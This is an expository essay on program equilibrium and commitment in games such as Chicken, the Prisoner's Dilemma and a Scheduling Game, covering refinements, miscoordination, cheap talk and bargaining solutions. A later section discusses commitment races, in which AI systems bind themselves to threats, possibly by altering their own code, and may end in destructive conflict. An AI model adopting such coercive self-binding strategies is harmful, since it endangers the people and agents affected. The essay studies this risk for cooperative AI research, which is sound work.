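Tennenholtz's theorem allows (4, 1) in Chicken as a program equilibrium outcome, just as it allows (3, 3). It also allows more lopsided splits and outcomes that are bad for both players.

### A split of 4⅓ to 1

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, let the target be for player 2 always to cooperate and for player 1 to defect with probability 2/3. Player 1 then averages 1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 5 = 4⅓, and player 2 averages 1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 0 = 1. To enforce this, both players submit Tennenholtz's program with these entries in its table:

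```
X(1,1) := cooperate with probability 1/3, otherwise defect
X(2,2) := cooperate
X(1,2) := defect
X(2,1) := defect
```

If player 1 submits anything else, player 2's program defects, and player 1's payoff falls from 4⅓ to at most 1. Player 2 can't gain by deviating either, as the table below shows for several programs she might submit.

| Player 2's program | Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
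| The program above | defects 2/3 of the time | cooperates | 4⅓, 1 |
| Always cooperate | defects | cooperates | 5, 0 |
| Always defect | defects | defects | 1, 1 |
| The same program with the target (3, 3) | defects | defects | 1, 1 |

In the last row, player 2 insists on an equal split. This reduces player 1's payoff considerably, but player 2 gains nothing.

The base game has no such equilibrium. If player 1 cooperated a third of the time regardless of what player 2 did, player 2 would defect and average 2⅓. The base game's only equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives each player 1. The programs raise the total payoff from 2 to 5⅓, and player 1 gets the whole increase.

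Player 2 is exactly indifferent here, but the example doesn't depend on this tie. If player 1 defects with probability 5/8 instead, the payoffs are 4.25 and 1.125, and player 2 loses by submitting any other program.

### Outcomes that are bad for everyone

Now let both drivers in Chicken dare independently with probability d. Writing s for 1 − d, the probability of swerving, each driver averages

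3s² + sd + 4sd = 5s − 2s².

This equals 1 when s is about 0.22 and d is about 0.78. The drivers then crash 61 per cent of the time. Since 1 is each driver's minimax value, Tennenholtz's program sustains this outcome too.

Every equilibrium of the base game is better than this outcome for at least one driver and worse for neither. The mixed equilibrium, for example, gives each of them 2. In the base game, a driver whose opponent dared 78 per cent of the time would swerve and average 1.44. She can't do this in the program game, because if she switches to a program that swerves, her opponent's program reads it and dares every time.

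A blog post called *hell is game theory folk theorems* describes a more extreme case. A hundred prisoners each have a dial that runs from 30 to 100, and the temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of the hundred settings. Everyone wants the temperature as low as possible, yet the repeated game has an equilibrium in which it stays at 99. If anyone sets a dial below 99, all the prisoners set theirs to 100 in the next round.

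Programs can produce the same result in a single round. Each prisoner submits a program that chooses 99 if all hundred program texts match and 100 otherwise. If one prisoner instead submits a program that chooses 30, the other 99 programs choose 100 and the temperature rises to 99.3. Each prisoner submits the matching program because, given what the others have submitted, anything else would make her hotter. The programs are binding, so the punishment happens even if no prisoner wants it. This answers, for the program game, an objection from several readers of the post that nobody would want to punish a prisoner for cooling the room.

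### What the equilibrium condition compares

Tennenholtz's theorem requires only that a target give each player at least her minimax value. The condition doesn't take into account how one player's payoff compares with another's, how the target compares with other outcomes the players could have reached, or what each player needs.

A harsher punishment lowers the payoff a player will accept, so programs can sustain more outcomes. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma where players can also attack, the only equilibrium of the base game is still (1, 1), but each player's minimax value is 0 instead of 1. Programs can then sustain (5, 0), in which player 1 always defects and player 2 always cooperates. Nobody attacks in this equilibrium. Player 2 accepts 0 because player 1's program would attack her if she submitted any other program.

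A character in the thermostat post suspects that an option to punish makes more bad equilibria possible without adding any good ones. This is nearly right, because any existing outcome that becomes an equilibrium when the option lowers players' minimax values must give some player less than her old minimax value. Otherwise it would already have been an equilibrium. Simulation can have a similar effect. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites work by Kovařík and colleagues in which agents can give up some of their payoff to simulate each other. Simulation can bring about cooperation, but it can also lower welfare by making new threats possible.

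### Three different complaints

People may object to these equilibria because the outcome is unequal, because it is inefficient, or because one player extracted it by a threat.

Inequality is the hardest to define because, unlike inefficiency, it requires us to compare payoffs between players. If we doubled all of player 2's payoffs, the equilibria would stay the same, but the split of 4⅓ to 1 would become 4⅓ to 2. In a symmetric game, it is natural to use the same scale for both players, so intuitions about equal shares make sense. In other games, we need a further argument for how to weigh one player's gains against the other's.

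Threats are harder to define, since (3, 3) also depends on punishment. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that conditional commitments can support both the promises and the threats that a cooperative venture may need. According to *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021), Thomas Schelling argued in 1956 that an irreversible commitment can serve as a threat and benefit the player who makes it. Separating extortion from ordinary enforcement requires a baseline, and one reasonable choice is what the player would have received in the base game, without programs. With that baseline, the three complaints apply to different payoffs.

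| Outcome | Unequal? | Inefficient? | Worse than the base game? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma (3, 3) | No | No | No |
| Prisoner's Dilemma (4⅓, 1) | Yes | No | No |
| Prisoner's Dilemma (1, 1) | No | Yes | No |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with attacks (5, 0) | Yes | No | Yes, for player 2 |
| Chicken (4, 1) | Yes | No | Depends on the baseline |
| Chicken (1, 1) | No | Yes | Yes, for at least one driver |

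Player 2 can't complain of extortion at (4⅓, 1), because player 1 threatens only to do what he would have done anyway. In Chicken, whether the driver who gets 1 at (4, 1) can complain depends on which equilibrium of the base game we compare it with. She would average 2 in the mixed equilibrium, but (4, 1) is itself an equilibrium.

### Whether we can dismiss these equilibria

The theorem proves that an outcome is possible but doesn't show how likely it is. One commenter on the thermostat post accepts that payoffs that meet the theorem's conditions are more likely than payoffs that don't, but sees no reason to think each one is likely enough to worry about. That is a fair reading of the theorem, but it applies equally to (3, 3), so anyone who dismisses the bad equilibria for this reason can't use the theorem to argue that cooperation is likely.

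Evidence about which equilibria are likely has to come from outside the folk theorems. Duclaux and colleagues enumerate the equilibria when players must choose from eight programs for a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 2 and mutual defection pays 0. In some equilibria the players always cooperate, and in others they always defect. In another, both players randomise over three of the programs, both cooperate with probability 11/18, and average 1.5 each. In simulations where more successful programs spread through a population, every run ended in full cooperation. This gives some reason to expect efficient outcomes, but it is little evidence about inequality, because none of the eight programs is designed to enforce an unequal split.

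Unfair equilibria are also hard to defend on the grounds that each player still gets at least her minimax value, because outside the Prisoner's Dilemma this guarantees very little. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the defence has some force, since the minimax value is also what she would get without programs. In Chicken, though, it is half of what the drivers average in the mixed equilibrium, and in the temperature game it leaves the prisoners at 99.3 degrees when they could have had 30. A player can't escape an unfair outcome by refusing to commit to a program, because the other programs can treat her refusal as a deviation.

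A more promising response is to add a requirement that the bad equilibria fail. Game theorists call such requirements refinements.

Keeping only efficient equilibria removes (1, 1) from both games and leaves the prisoners at 30 degrees. It does not remove (4⅓, 1), or (4, 1) in Chicken, because any change that helps the worse-off player hurts the other.

Symmetry, the requirement that players in identical positions get identical payoffs, rules out (4⅓, 1) and (4, 1). But it allows every equal split between (1, 1) and (3, 3), including the one in which the drivers usually crash. Efficiency and symmetry together leave only (3, 3) in both games. Many games aren't symmetric, however, and for those we would need a particular fairness rule. Requiring the players to submit identical programs wouldn't guarantee equal payoffs either, because the players who get 4⅓ and 1 submit the same text.

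Dominance works well when there are few programs to choose from. Kalai and colleagues show this with a divorcing couple, who can each hire a tough or a flexible lawyer, or go without one and either cooperate or be aggressive. Hiring the flexible lawyer is weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than another choice and sometimes better. It is a best reply to all four choices, and the only best reply to another flexible lawyer. If both spouses rule out dominated choices, they get (3, 3).

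If players can choose any program, no program is dominated in the Prisoner's Dilemma. For any program p, there is an opposing program that cooperates if it reads exactly the text of p and defects otherwise. Against that opponent, p earns at least 3 and every other program earns at most 1. So no other program does at least as well as p against every opponent, which it would have to do to dominate p. The same argument works in Chicken, with an opponent that swerves only against p.

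An equilibrium is strict if any player who switches programs on her own ends up worse off. Requiring strictness rules out (4⅓, 1), because player 2 could switch to a program that always defects and still get 1, but it doesn't rule out (4.25, 1.125). In Chicken, it still allows an equilibrium in which both drivers dare three-quarters of the time and average 1.125. It also rules out some of the equilibria we might most want to keep. If both players of the Prisoner's Dilemma submit FairBot, which cooperates when it can prove that its opponent will, either could switch to a program that always cooperates and still get 3, so the equilibrium isn't strict. Two copies of CliqueBot do form a strict equilibrium, because CliqueBot defects against any program that isn't an exact copy of itself, even if the difference is harmless.

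We could also require that no group of players can gain by switching together. For two players, this removes any equilibrium that both could improve on, but it leaves (4⅓, 1), since player 1 would refuse any change that helped player 2. In the prisoners' game, if k prisoners deviate to 30 while everyone else chooses 100, the temperature is 100 − 0.7k. Two deviators are enough to improve on 99, because they bring it down to 98.6. A follow-up post, *Milder temperature makes a hell stable*, replies that a less extreme temperature is harder to escape. At 65 degrees, for example, 51 prisoners would have to deviate together before any of them gained. Only the equilibrium at 30 degrees withstands deviations by groups of every size, but forming a large group requires coordination that the prisoners lack.

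### Limiting the programs on offer

An institution could rule out bad equilibria by restricting what players may submit. Kalai and colleagues built their devices to reach every feasible and individually rational payoff, but they remark that it may be desirable to offer a smaller set that reaches only the efficient payoffs, or only "fair" ones. The divorcing couple's four choices nearly achieve this. The only equilibrium payoffs are (3, 3) and (1, 1), so no unequal split is an equilibrium, although mutual aggression still is.

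Not every restriction helps. Renou's *Bilateral Commitment* studies players who can only commit to choosing from a subset of their actions. The outcomes they can reach this way are generally inefficient, and letting them commit step by step doesn't change which outcomes they can reach. No such unconditional commitment leads to mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out, because a player who gives up the option to defect only becomes easier to exploit.

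Too much freedom to promise payments can be just as harmful. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) considers players who can promise each other money before they act. In its version of Chicken, the outcome with the highest total payoff has player 1 swerve and player 2 go straight, for payoffs of (1, 2). But player 1 can promise player 2 a payment of 20 if that outcome occurs. Swerving would then be so expensive for player 1 that he is certain to go straight, so player 2 has to swerve. Player 1 gets 2 without ever paying the 20, and player 2 gets 0.

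Their remedy is to cap the promises and spread them over many rounds, with a new round only if everyone agrees. They illustrate it with this game:

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays A | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 plays B | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

Both players choose A in the only equilibrium. If player 1 could make one unlimited offer, he would need to promise only 1 to make (B, B) an equilibrium, and player 2 would get −2 there, less than she started with. With a cap of 1 per round, player 1 can instead promise 1 in each of six rounds, which changes the payoffs at (B, B) to (4, 3). If anyone departs from this plan, the promises stop and both play A. A single round of promises is too small to disrupt that punishment.

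Geffner and colleagues prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, this procedure can sustain any outcome that maximises the players' total payoff and makes everyone better off than in some equilibrium of the original game. It may also add inefficient equilibria, but these stay close to the original game's equilibria because any player can stop the process after the first small promises. The procedure leaves open how the players divide the gains, and Geffner and colleagues suggest fixing a default, such as equal shares or shares in proportion to what each player would have had anyway.

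### Xiong's commitment design

*Commitment Design* (Xiong 2018, marked as preliminary) considers a planner who wants an efficient outcome but doesn't know which game the players are in. She therefore can't order them to play that outcome and can only impose a procedure for making commitments.

In Xiong's procedure, the players negotiate for up to K rounds. In each round, they take turns announcing a strategy and then vote. If everyone accepts, the announced strategies become binding, and a severe penalty deters anyone from breaking them. If anyone objects, the announcements lapse and the next round begins. If the last round also fails, the players play the game without commitments.

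An extra round can't make anyone worse off, because each player can veto and get what she would have got with one round fewer. If that result is inefficient, the players can use the extra round to agree on something better for everyone. A finite game has finitely many outcomes, so these improvements must eventually stop, which can happen only at an efficient outcome. Xiong proves that with enough rounds every equilibrium is efficient, provided that no player is indifferent between two outcomes unless everyone is. Without that condition, at least one equilibrium is efficient. An earlier procedure, from *Sequential Commitment Games* (2017), guaranteed efficiency for two players but not for four.

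This proof assumes that the players of the base game move in turn. For simultaneous games, Xiong gets the stronger result by penalising everyone if the last round ends without agreement. That version gives very different results in this report's two games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the last round would lead to mutual defection, since whoever announces second will always defect. In the round before, player 1 can announce cooperation. Player 2 then does best to announce cooperation too, because player 1 would veto any outcome that gave player 1 less than 1, and both get 3.

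In Chicken, player 1 announces in the last round that he will dare, so player 2 swerves and gets 1 rather than crash and get 0. Earlier rounds don't change this, because player 1 will veto any agreement that gives him less than 4. The outcome is (4, 1), which is efficient. If player 2 announced first, it would be (1, 4). Xiong makes the same point about order using the Battle of the Sexes, where whoever commits first gets her favourite outcome.

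### Who would choose the set

Kalai and colleagues ask whether commitment devices come from an outside body or from the players themselves. An outside body may have its own interests. *Conditional Recall* (2025) cites work by Akbarpour and Li on auctioneers who exploit the information bidders give them, which makes many standard auction rules unworkable unless the auctioneer is also bound. The outside body would also have to stop players from committing by other means. That would be difficult on a public blockchain, where anyone can deploy a contract.

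If the players choose the set themselves, they may disagree about it for the same reasons they disagree about the outcome. Under Xiong's procedure, each driver in Chicken would insist on announcing first, because the order decides who gets 4 and who gets 1. They could toss a coin to decide the order, which would give each driver 2.5 on average, but each would get 3 if both swerved.

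## How players who aim at different equilibria miscoordinate

To check whether two programs are in equilibrium, we hold each player's program fixed and ask whether the other player could do better with a different one. A player can use this check to choose a program only if she already knows what the other will submit. In a program game both players submit at the same time, and the folk theorems don't explain how they would come to expect the same equilibrium. If they expect different ones, each may submit a program that is part of some equilibrium, but the two programs may not be in equilibrium with each other. If the outcome is also inefficient, the players have miscoordinated.

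### Players who agree on the outcome

This can happen even when nobody disagrees about anything. Suppose both players of the Prisoner's Dilemma want (3, 3) and both decide to submit CliqueBot, but there are k equally natural ways to write it, with different variable names or spacing. If each player picks a version at random, the texts match with probability 1/k and both players get 3. Otherwise both programs defect and the players get 1. Each player's expected payoff is

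3 × 1/k + 1 × (1 − 1/k) = 1 + 2/k.

With two versions the expected payoff is 2, with ten it is 1.2, and with a hundred it is 1.02. Neither player can improve on this by submitting a different program, because each version cooperates with exactly one text. Picking a version at random is therefore also an equilibrium, and with many versions it is hardly better than mutual defection.

The players lose nothing by trying, since a failed check leaves them with the 1 they would have had without programs. But in Chicken, a failed check leads to a crash, which gives both drivers 0. If both aim for (3, 3) and each picks at random among k versions of Tennenholtz's program, each averages 3/k. With four or more versions, that is less than the 1 a driver can guarantee by always swerving.

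Players can avoid this problem by using programs that check behaviour instead of text, or by agreeing beforehand on which version to use. Coordination is harder when players want different outcomes.

### Players who want different outcomes

Suppose player 1 submits Tennenholtz's program with the target (4, 1), while player 2 submits it with the target (1, 4). Because the targets differ, the two program texts differ, so each program detects a mismatch and punishes the other player by daring. Both players get 0, although either could have guaranteed herself 1. The table shows all four combinations of these two targets.

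| Chicken, with Tennenholtz's program | Player 2's target is (4, 1) | Player 2's target is (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1's target is (4, 1) | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1's target is (1, 4) | 0, 0 | 1, 4 |

If each driver picks a target by tossing a coin, each averages 1.25, compared with 2 in the mixed equilibrium of the base game, where the drivers also toss coins. The difference comes from the lower left cell, where each driver aims for the outcome that is better for the other. In the base game, two drivers who both give way swerve and get 3 each. In the program game they crash, as two greedy drivers would, because the programs check only whether their texts match, and the texts differ.

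The coin toss is also an optimistic assumption. Against an opponent who is equally likely to pick either target, a driver averages 2 by aiming for her favourite outcome and 0.5 by aiming for the other, so she would aim for her favourite. The two choices are equally good only if her opponent aims for his own favourite four times in five. Each then averages 0.8, which is less than she would get by swerving whatever happens.

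### The Scheduling Game

The players so far picked their programs more or less blindly. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) shows that players can also miscoordinate when each chooses the best program given their beliefs about what the other will submit. In the paper's Scheduling Game, two people delegate the choice of a meeting time to AI assistants, and they meet only if both assistants choose the same slot.

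| Scheduling Game | Player 2 picks slot 1 | Player 2 picks slot 2 | Player 2 picks slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks slot 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 picks slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 picks slot 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 likes slot 1 best and player 2 likes slot 2 best. Consider two programs that player 2 might submit:

- a stubborn program, "always slot 2";
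- a flexible program, which chooses slot 1 if player 1's text is "always slot 1" and otherwise chooses slot 2.

Player 1 has some reason to expect player 2 to use the flexible program. With it, she gets her favourite slot against any opponent who gives way, and she still gets a meeting if player 1 is stubborn.

Suppose player 1 thinks player 2 will submit the flexible program with probability c and the stubborn one otherwise. If he submits "always slot 1", he expects 3c. If he submits anything else, player 2's program will choose slot 2 whether it is flexible or stubborn, so he can get at most 1. Being stubborn is therefore optimal for him whenever c is at least 1/3. Player 2 can reason the same way about player 1. Both then submit their stubborn programs, their assistants choose different slots, and both players get 0.

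Players can miscoordinate even if their beliefs aren't far wrong. Player 1 could think player 2 is 60 per cent likely to be stubborn and still expect 1.2 from being stubborn himself. Knowing that the other player is rational wouldn't help, because the flexible program is a best reply for someone who is unsure whether her opponent will insist on his own slot or give way, and he could reasonably do either. The players would also fail to meet if both submitted flexible programs. Neither text would read "always slot 1" or "always slot 2", so each program would choose its owner's favourite slot.

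DiGiovanni and colleagues analyse this outcome as a subjective equilibrium, which consists of a program and a belief for each player. Player i's belief β_i is a probability distribution over the programs that the other player, j, might submit. The programs p1* and p2* and the two beliefs form a subjective equilibrium if each p_i* maximises

the expected value of u_i(p_i(p_j), p_j(p_i)) when p_j is drawn from β_i.

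The beliefs don't have to be correct. If each player is correctly certain of the other's program, the condition reduces to ordinary program equilibrium.

Without some restriction on beliefs, subjective equilibrium rules out very little. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every program is the best reply to an opponent that cooperates only with that program's exact text, so every pair of programs is a subjective equilibrium for some beliefs. The Scheduling Game is more worrying because the beliefs in it are plausible, though it doesn't show how often people would hold them. As a remedy, DiGiovanni and colleagues propose submitting programs that can renegotiate a failed outcome.

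### Talking before submitting

Kalai and colleagues, who proved the commitment folk theorem, acknowledge that their equilibria require "a high degree of coordination" because there are so many of them. They imagine a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office with a large, perhaps infinite, stock of contracts. Each can sign any contract, but the sale goes through only if both sign the same one. Kalai and colleagues find it hard to imagine the two managing this without communication. They think success is fairly likely if the buyer and seller can first use cheap talk, which is non-binding communication that doesn't directly affect their payoffs.

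Cheap talk works only if the listener has reason to believe it. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) give two tests for a statement about what the speaker intends to do. The statement is self-committing if the speaker wants to carry it out once the listener believes it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. "I will cooperate" fails both tests in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. The speaker would rather defect even if the listener believes her, and she wants him to believe her whatever she plans to do.

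Programs change this. Suppose player 1 announces that she will submit version 7 of CliqueBot. If player 2 believes her, he will submit version 7 too. His copy will defect against any other text, so she gets 3 by keeping her word and at most 1 by breaking it. So when both players want (3, 3), cheap talk should be enough to settle which text to use. This supports Kalai and colleagues' reply, at least in this case.

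Kalai and colleagues also give the example of a custody dispute, in which the players' interests conflict. Each parent can insist or yield. If exactly one insists, that parent gets custody and a payoff of 3, and the other gets 2. Otherwise both get 0. Kalai and colleagues suggest a contract that lets a coin toss decide who insists, which gives each parent 2.5 on average. But both have to sign it, and each would prefer a contract that awards her custody. A parent who expects the other to give in has a reason to hold out for that contract, so the parents still have to settle which contract to sign.

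Farrell and Rabin discuss this difficulty for a couple who play the Battle of the Sexes when choosing an event for the evening. If both announce the same event, they will very probably go there. If each announces their own favourite, both statements pass both tests, but the players are no nearer to an agreement. People who only want to coordinate can keep talking until they succeed, but people whose preferences conflict may use up much of the gain in bargaining over it.

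Farrell and Rabin cite experiments by Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross suggesting that talk improves coordination in this game and that several rounds work better than one. In a somewhat similar game, though, announcements by both players seemed much less effective than announcements by only one. Letting only one player talk would make coordination easier, but she would presumably announce the equilibrium she prefers, so the players would have to agree on who speaks.

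### How much talk can guarantee

Under certain assumptions, the losses from such bargaining are limited. Rabin (1994), in *A Model of Pre-Game Communication*, considers two players who know each other's payoffs and can talk for a long time before they act. If their talk and play together form an equilibrium, each player gets at least as much as in her worst Pareto-efficient Nash equilibrium, because she can always stop arguing and let the other choose.

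How much this guarantee is worth depends on the game. In the Scheduling Game, the efficient equilibria give (3, 1) and (1, 3), so each player is sure of 1, well above her minimax value of 3/7. Player 2 can hold player 1 to 3/7 by choosing slot 1 with probability 1/7 and each of the other slots with probability 3/7. In Chicken, the efficient equilibria of the base game give (4, 1) and (1, 4), so the guarantee is again 1, but a driver can get 1 without any talk by swerving.

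The guarantee also assumes that the players are in equilibrium, and they miscoordinate when they aren't. DiGiovanni and colleagues point out that the guarantee fails in a second case Rabin analysed, in which players may be mistaken about each other's strategies. If two people each wait for the other to concede, they may still be waiting when they have to submit their programs.

Heller and Kuzmics (2020), in *Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values*, reach a more hopeful conclusion for coordination games in which preferences are private and players talk before they choose. They consider only renegotiation-proof equilibria, roughly those that the players would have no joint reason to abandon for another. In all of these equilibria, players never miscoordinate, they choose the outcome they both prefer if there is one, and they tell each other which outcome they prefer but not how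 strongly.

The result depends heavily on this requirement. Games with cheap talk always have "babbling" equilibria too, in which the players ignore everything they hear, and Farrell and Rabin find these absurd for people who share a language. But a result about which equilibria are stable doesn't explain how two players who have never met would arrive at the same one.

### Options that stand out

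People sometimes coordinate without talking by choosing an option that stands out, which Thomas Schelling called a focal point. In his best-known example, people who have agreed to meet in New York but forgotten to say where go to Grand Central Station. Players who both want to submit CliqueBot might similarly coordinate by copying the version printed in a well-known paper.

Focal points seem to work much less well when the players' interests conflict. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich tested this in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008). In one game (described in the web appendix), participants imagined that they and a University of Chicago student each had to choose a Chicago skyscraper to go to. Players often coordinated on the option with the more prominent label when both got the same payoff wherever they met. When the players' payoffs differed even slightly, the labels lost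 much of their effect and players frequently failed to coordinate.

Parravano and Poulsen (2015) varied the size of the payoffs and found that higher stakes increased coordination on the prominent label only in games with symmetric payoffs. In games with asymmetric payoffs, the stakes made no difference, and players coordinated about as often as they would in the mixed equilibrium.

That can be a poor result. In the mixed equilibrium of the custody game, for example, each parent insists with probability 3/5. Exactly one of them insists 48 per cent of the time, and each parent gets an average payoff of 1.2. Either parent would do better if she always yielded and the other always insisted, because she would then get 2.

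These experiments are about labels, but payoffs can also make an outcome stand out. In Chicken, (3, 3) is the only outcome that is both efficient and equal, so two drivers might well aim for it without any discussion. The Scheduling Game is less clear. Slot 3 gives both players the same payoff of 1, but a shared coin toss between the other two slots would give each player 2 on average. Players who use the payoffs to coordinate need the same idea of what is fair.

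### Committing first

A player who can't persuade the other to accept her preferred equilibrium can try to force it by committing first. In Chicken, a driver who publishes an irrevocable program that always dares gets a payoff of 4, because the other driver's best response is to swerve.

An unconditional commitment of this kind is useless in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but going first becomes valuable when a player can commit to a program that reacts to the other player's text. If player 1 publishes Tennenholtz's program with the target (4.25, 1.125), player 2 would get a lower payoff from any other program, so she submits the same one.

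If going first is an advantage, both players will want to do it. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that this could lead to disaster between advanced AI systems. His argument concerns "consequentialists", meaning agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and it will give in to any credible threat. It therefore gains by committing before it learns what others have committed to. If two agents both do this without knowing of each other's commitments, they may end up like two drivers in Chicken who have both thrown their steering wheels out of the window and can no longer swerve.

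Here "first" refers to what each agent knows, not to clock time, so there can be a race even in a program game, where everyone submits at once. A program that always chooses slot 1 ignores player 2's program, so it works like a commitment made before player 2's. It succeeds against the flexible program, which reads its opponent's text and adapts, but fails against another inflexible one.

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may fail to avoid this danger, because they are racing to commit first and so commit before they have thought enough to know which commitments are sensible. As a group they would gain by learning more first, but each does better by committing a little earlier than the rest. In his example, two AI systems each decide early on to punish anyone who bullies them, but their standards for what counts as bullying differ slightly. When they meet many years later, they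 are locked into a war.

Another objection is that people seldom make ruinous threats or fight destructive battles over them, so perhaps AI systems won't either. Kokotajlo replies that an AI system could bind itself far more easily than a person can, by altering its own code, and that others would find its threats more credible. The system might also be harder to retaliate against and have less reason to worry about its reputation. He adds that people do fight such battles, especially where no authority can stop them. These are reasons to take the problem seriously, but they aren't evidence that it is likely, and Kokotajlo says he isn't certain it is a big problem.

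The race also depends on opponents giving in. Suppose player 2's program swerves slightly less than three-quarters of the time against a driver who always dares. Player 1 then averages slightly less than 3 by always daring, so he would do better to agree to (3, 3). If he knows player 2 will respond this way, he has no reason to race.

Player 1 may commit himself before he learns of player 2's policy. The drivers then crash about a quarter of the time, and player 2 averages about 0.75, although she could get 1 by always swerving. Once she knows that he is committed, she would rather swerve, so her policy deters him only if she has bound herself to it in advance. Refusing to be exploited is therefore also an early commitment, and it can conflict with the commitments of other players.

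The blog post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, proposed solving the problem by having each side avoid simulating the other until it has made its own commitment, so that the other side's commitments can't influence it. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The remaining claim is that if the two sides' commitments conflict only slightly, the proposed method can stop the conflict from becoming a disaster. Even if that is right, two sides that commit without looking at each other can't be sure the conflict will be slight. In Chicken, for example, two drivers who both commit to daring this way will crash.

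## Writing a fairness rule into the program

In Chicken, two drivers who aim for different outcomes crash because each program enforces a target that its owner picked. A program could instead calculate its target from the payoffs, using a rule for dividing gains fairly, and punish an opponent that aims for a different one. If both players' programs use the same rule, they reach the same target without discussion, and neither player can use her program to enforce a lopsided split. Kalai and colleagues suggested offering only commitment devices that lead to "fair" outcomes, and they trace such proposals to John Nash and Howard Raiffa in 1953.

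Writing a fairness rule into the program works well in symmetric games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, all the rules described below can give (3, 3), and in the Scheduling Game they give each player 2 on average if the players can share a coin toss. In asymmetric games, the rules often select different outcomes.

### Three ways to divide the gains

Economists call such a rule a bargaining solution. It has two inputs. One is the set of feasible payoffs, and the other is the disagreement point, the pair of payoffs that the players get if they fail to agree. A player's gain is her payoff minus her payoff at the disagreement point. Three well-known solutions are:

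- The Nash solution maximises the product of the two players' gains.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the players the largest gains that are in proportion to the most each could have gained.
- The egalitarian solution makes the smaller of the two gains as large as possible, which usually means equal gains.

Suppose the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the feasible payoffs fill a four-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (0, 5), (5, 5) and (10, 0). The efficient outcomes lie on the line from (5, 5) to (10, 0), where the payoffs add up to 10. If player 1 gets x, the product of the gains is x(10 − x). Since x is at least 5 on this line, the product is largest at (5, 5), which is the Nash solution. It is also the egalitarian solution, because both players gain the same amount. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the gains in proportion to the most each player could gain, which is 10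 for player 1 and 5 for player 2, so it gives about (6.67, 3.33).

Nash proved in 1950 that his solution is the only one that meets four conditions. The outcome must be efficient, and it must treat the players alike if their positions are the same. It must not depend on the units used to measure either player's payoffs. Finally, removing options the players wouldn't have chosen must not change the outcome, a condition known as independence of irrelevant alternatives.

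The last condition is the controversial one. Suppose the players could divide 10 however they liked. All three solutions would give (5, 5). If a cap then prevents player 2 from getting more than 5, the feasible set becomes the one in our example. Since (5, 5) is still available, Nash's condition requires that the players still choose it. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, player 2 gets less than 5, because the cap has halved her maximum possible payoff.

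Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced this condition in 1975 with monotonicity, which says that a player shouldn't end up worse off when her options improve and the most the other player could get stays the same. The Nash solution can violate this. For example, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give (7.5, 7.5) on a feasible set with corners at (0, 0), (0, 10), (7.5, 7.5) and (10, 0). If the outcome (10, 7) and all lotteries that include it are added, player 2 can get at least as much as before whatever player 1 gets, yet the Nash solution moves to (10, 7) and player 2 loses 0.5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both players about 7.69.

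The egalitarian solution satisfies both of the disputed conditions, but it depends on the units of payoff. No rule meets all five conditions, so the players must choose which one to give up. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) likewise starts from axioms that several solutions share and shows that adding one more leads to either Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky, depending on which axiom is added.

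### When the players pick different rules

In our example, player 1 prefers the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and player 2 prefers the Nash solution. If each player's program accepts only the solution that player prefers, player 1 demands 6.67 and player 2 demands 5. These demands add up to 11.67, but only 10 is available, so each program punishes the other and both players get 0.

In our example, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are as far apart as they can be under the measure in Steinerberger (2026), *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem*. Steinerberger rescales every problem so that the most each player can get is 1, then measures the distance between the outcomes that different rules select. The largest possible distance between these two solutions is √5/6, or about 0.37.

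Other rules fall in between. Raiffa's continuous solution starts at the disagreement point and raises both players' payoffs continuously, in proportion to what each could still gain, which gives about (6, 4). The equal-area solution draws a line from the disagreement point that cuts the feasible set into two parts of equal area, which gives (6.25, 3.75). Either might appeal to the players as a compromise, but they would have to agree on which one. Steinerberger mentions some experimental evidence that people prefer outcomes closer to Kalai–Smorodinsky, which could help that rule become a convention.

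*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) calls this problem normative disagreement and illustrates it with a game in which two players get (4, 1) if both choose Bach, (2, 2) if both choose Stravinsky and nothing if they choose differently. Bach gives the highest total, Stravinsky is the egalitarian solution, and a shared coin toss between the two, worth (3, 1.5), is the Nash solution. A fairness rule excludes some equilibria, since no rule that treats the players impartially would select (1, 11) over (15, 10), but several defensible outcomes can remain.

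They tested this with agents that learned to play repeated games by trial and error. Each agent learned to maximise some measure of the two players' joint welfare and to punish an opponent that deviated from it. In one game, the agents moved around a grid collecting coins. They earned the highest total by always collecting shared coins together, but this benefited one of them more. A rule that penalises inequality would let the other agent sometimes take a coin for itself.

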